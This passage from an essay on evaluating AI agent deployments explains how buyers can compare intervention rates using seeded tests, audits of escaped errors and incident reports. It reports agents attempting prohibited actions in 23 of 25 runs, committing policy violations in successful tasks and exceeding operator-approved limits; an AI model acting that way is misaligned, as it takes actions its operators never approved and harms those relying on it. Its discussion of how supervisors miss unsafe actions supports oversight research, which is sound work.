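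Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Companies with sensitive systems may be less likely to agree, so the results may not apply to them. Users also chose their own mode, and those who could damage a production database may have preferred manual approval. Without the number of sessions behind each percentage, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

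A better study would grade a random sample of all sessions in each mode, including unflagged ones. It would also assign new users a default mode at random, so that users' own choices couldn't explain the difference.

### The minimum data for a comparison

A buyer who wants to compare two deployments needs six kinds of data besides their intervention rates. Each kind allows a further conclusion but takes effort to collect.

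| Data | What it adds | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Events by type and reason | How many interventions stopped something unsafe | Reviewers' time; they may read private messages |
| Watched exposure | How often people object to the actions they can see | Recording when staff are at their screens |
| Results on common tasks | How the agents behave when given the same work | A test environment and repeated runs |
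| Catch and false-alarm rates from seeded tests | How well supervisors notice unsafe actions, and an estimate of how many the agent takes | Interruptions to work; secrecy about the tests |
| Audited escaped errors | How many unsafe actions got through | The most labour; outsiders read confidential logs |
| Incidents by severity | How much harm followed | Legal and commercial risk for the operator |

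A buyer with only the first kind of data would know that supervisors stopped 80 unsafe actions in A and 56 in B, and might wrongly choose B. If supervisors in both deployments could see every action, watched exposure would not change the comparison.

Seeded tests can be used to estimate how many unsafe actions each agent takes, including those supervisors miss. Suppose an outside body planted 50 harmless imitations of unsafe actions in each deployment, and supervisors caught 40 in A and seven in B. Dividing the number of real unsafe actions supervisors stopped by these catch rates gives an estimate of 100 unsafe actions in A and 400 in B. Allowing for chance in the tests, the ranges are about 90 to 120 for A and 210 to 960 for B. Fifty tests in each deployment are enough to show that B's agent takes more unsafe actions, provided the imitations are as hard to spot as real errors.

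The audit of uninterrupted actions checks that assumption. If the seeded tests suggest that 20 errors escaped but the audit suggests 200, the seeded errors were probably too obvious.

An auditor can give both agents identical tasks in a test environment, which lets a buyer compare the agents without their supervisors. Template matching instead looks for similar tasks in past logs. Each identical task needs many repetitions. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task, so a single run would probably have looked safe. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the damage rate still went up to 37 percent.

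The auditor also has to read the logs of successful runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents in which nearly 40 percent of successful tasks involved a policy violation. A buyer who saw only the success rates would have counted those runs as good results.

Test results should separate what the agent attempted from what its environment allowed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only 23 distinguished, even partly, between attempts that the environment blocked and attempts that succeeded. In one evaluation that recorded both, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A buyer who plans to give an agent wider permissions needs to know about the 20 unsuccessful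 attempts, because wider permissions could let similar attempts succeed.

Incident reports have similar gaps. Bouke also reviewed 22 public incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, what their operators had approved. Nine reports left it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the approved limits, and most reports of incidents during evaluations omitted the date of detection. Bouke recommends that reports include both facts, whether the agent had a way to stop or ask for help, and which permissions or open connections made the incident possible. To compare deployments, operators should also report how severe the harm was and whether a supervisor could have seen the action in time. Without these details, a buyer cannot tell whether an incident resulted from the agent, its permissions or its supervision.

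Audits need the most labour. If each action takes five minutes to judge and two people judge it independently, auditing 500 actions from each of two deployments would take about 167 hours. Hospital reviews can take longer. The investigations that Cecil and colleagues studied took a median of one year, though much of that time was probably not spent reading notes. An auditor can save effort by sampling risky actions more heavily and weighting the results to match the whole deployment. The sample must include some apparently harmless actions, or the audit will miss any danger in them.

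Privacy is harder to protect, because an agent's logs may contain customers' records, passwords and unpublished code. A study could include only users who consent, but they may differ from the rest. Auditors could also work on the operator's premises and take away only counts, as Cecil and colleagues did when one researcher collected data at the regulator's site and the regulator checked it before release. Measuring watched exposure raises a concern for staff, because a record of when supervisors were active could also be used to monitor how hard they work. Operators can reduce this risk by publishing only totals for a whole deployment and deleting the individual records.

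Some results also have to stay confidential, because a list of the unsafe actions that supervisors usually miss would help an attacker. The seeded tests have to stay secret too. An independent auditor could keep those details private and publish the rates, sample sizes and intervals. Buyers would then have to trust the auditor's judgement, so the auditor should not depend on the operator for future work.

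If a buyer can obtain only one of the six, audited escaped errors are the best choice, because they directly measure what supervisors failed to prevent. Seeded tests are a cheaper second choice, but the buyer can't learn anything about the agent from them without the coded interventions.
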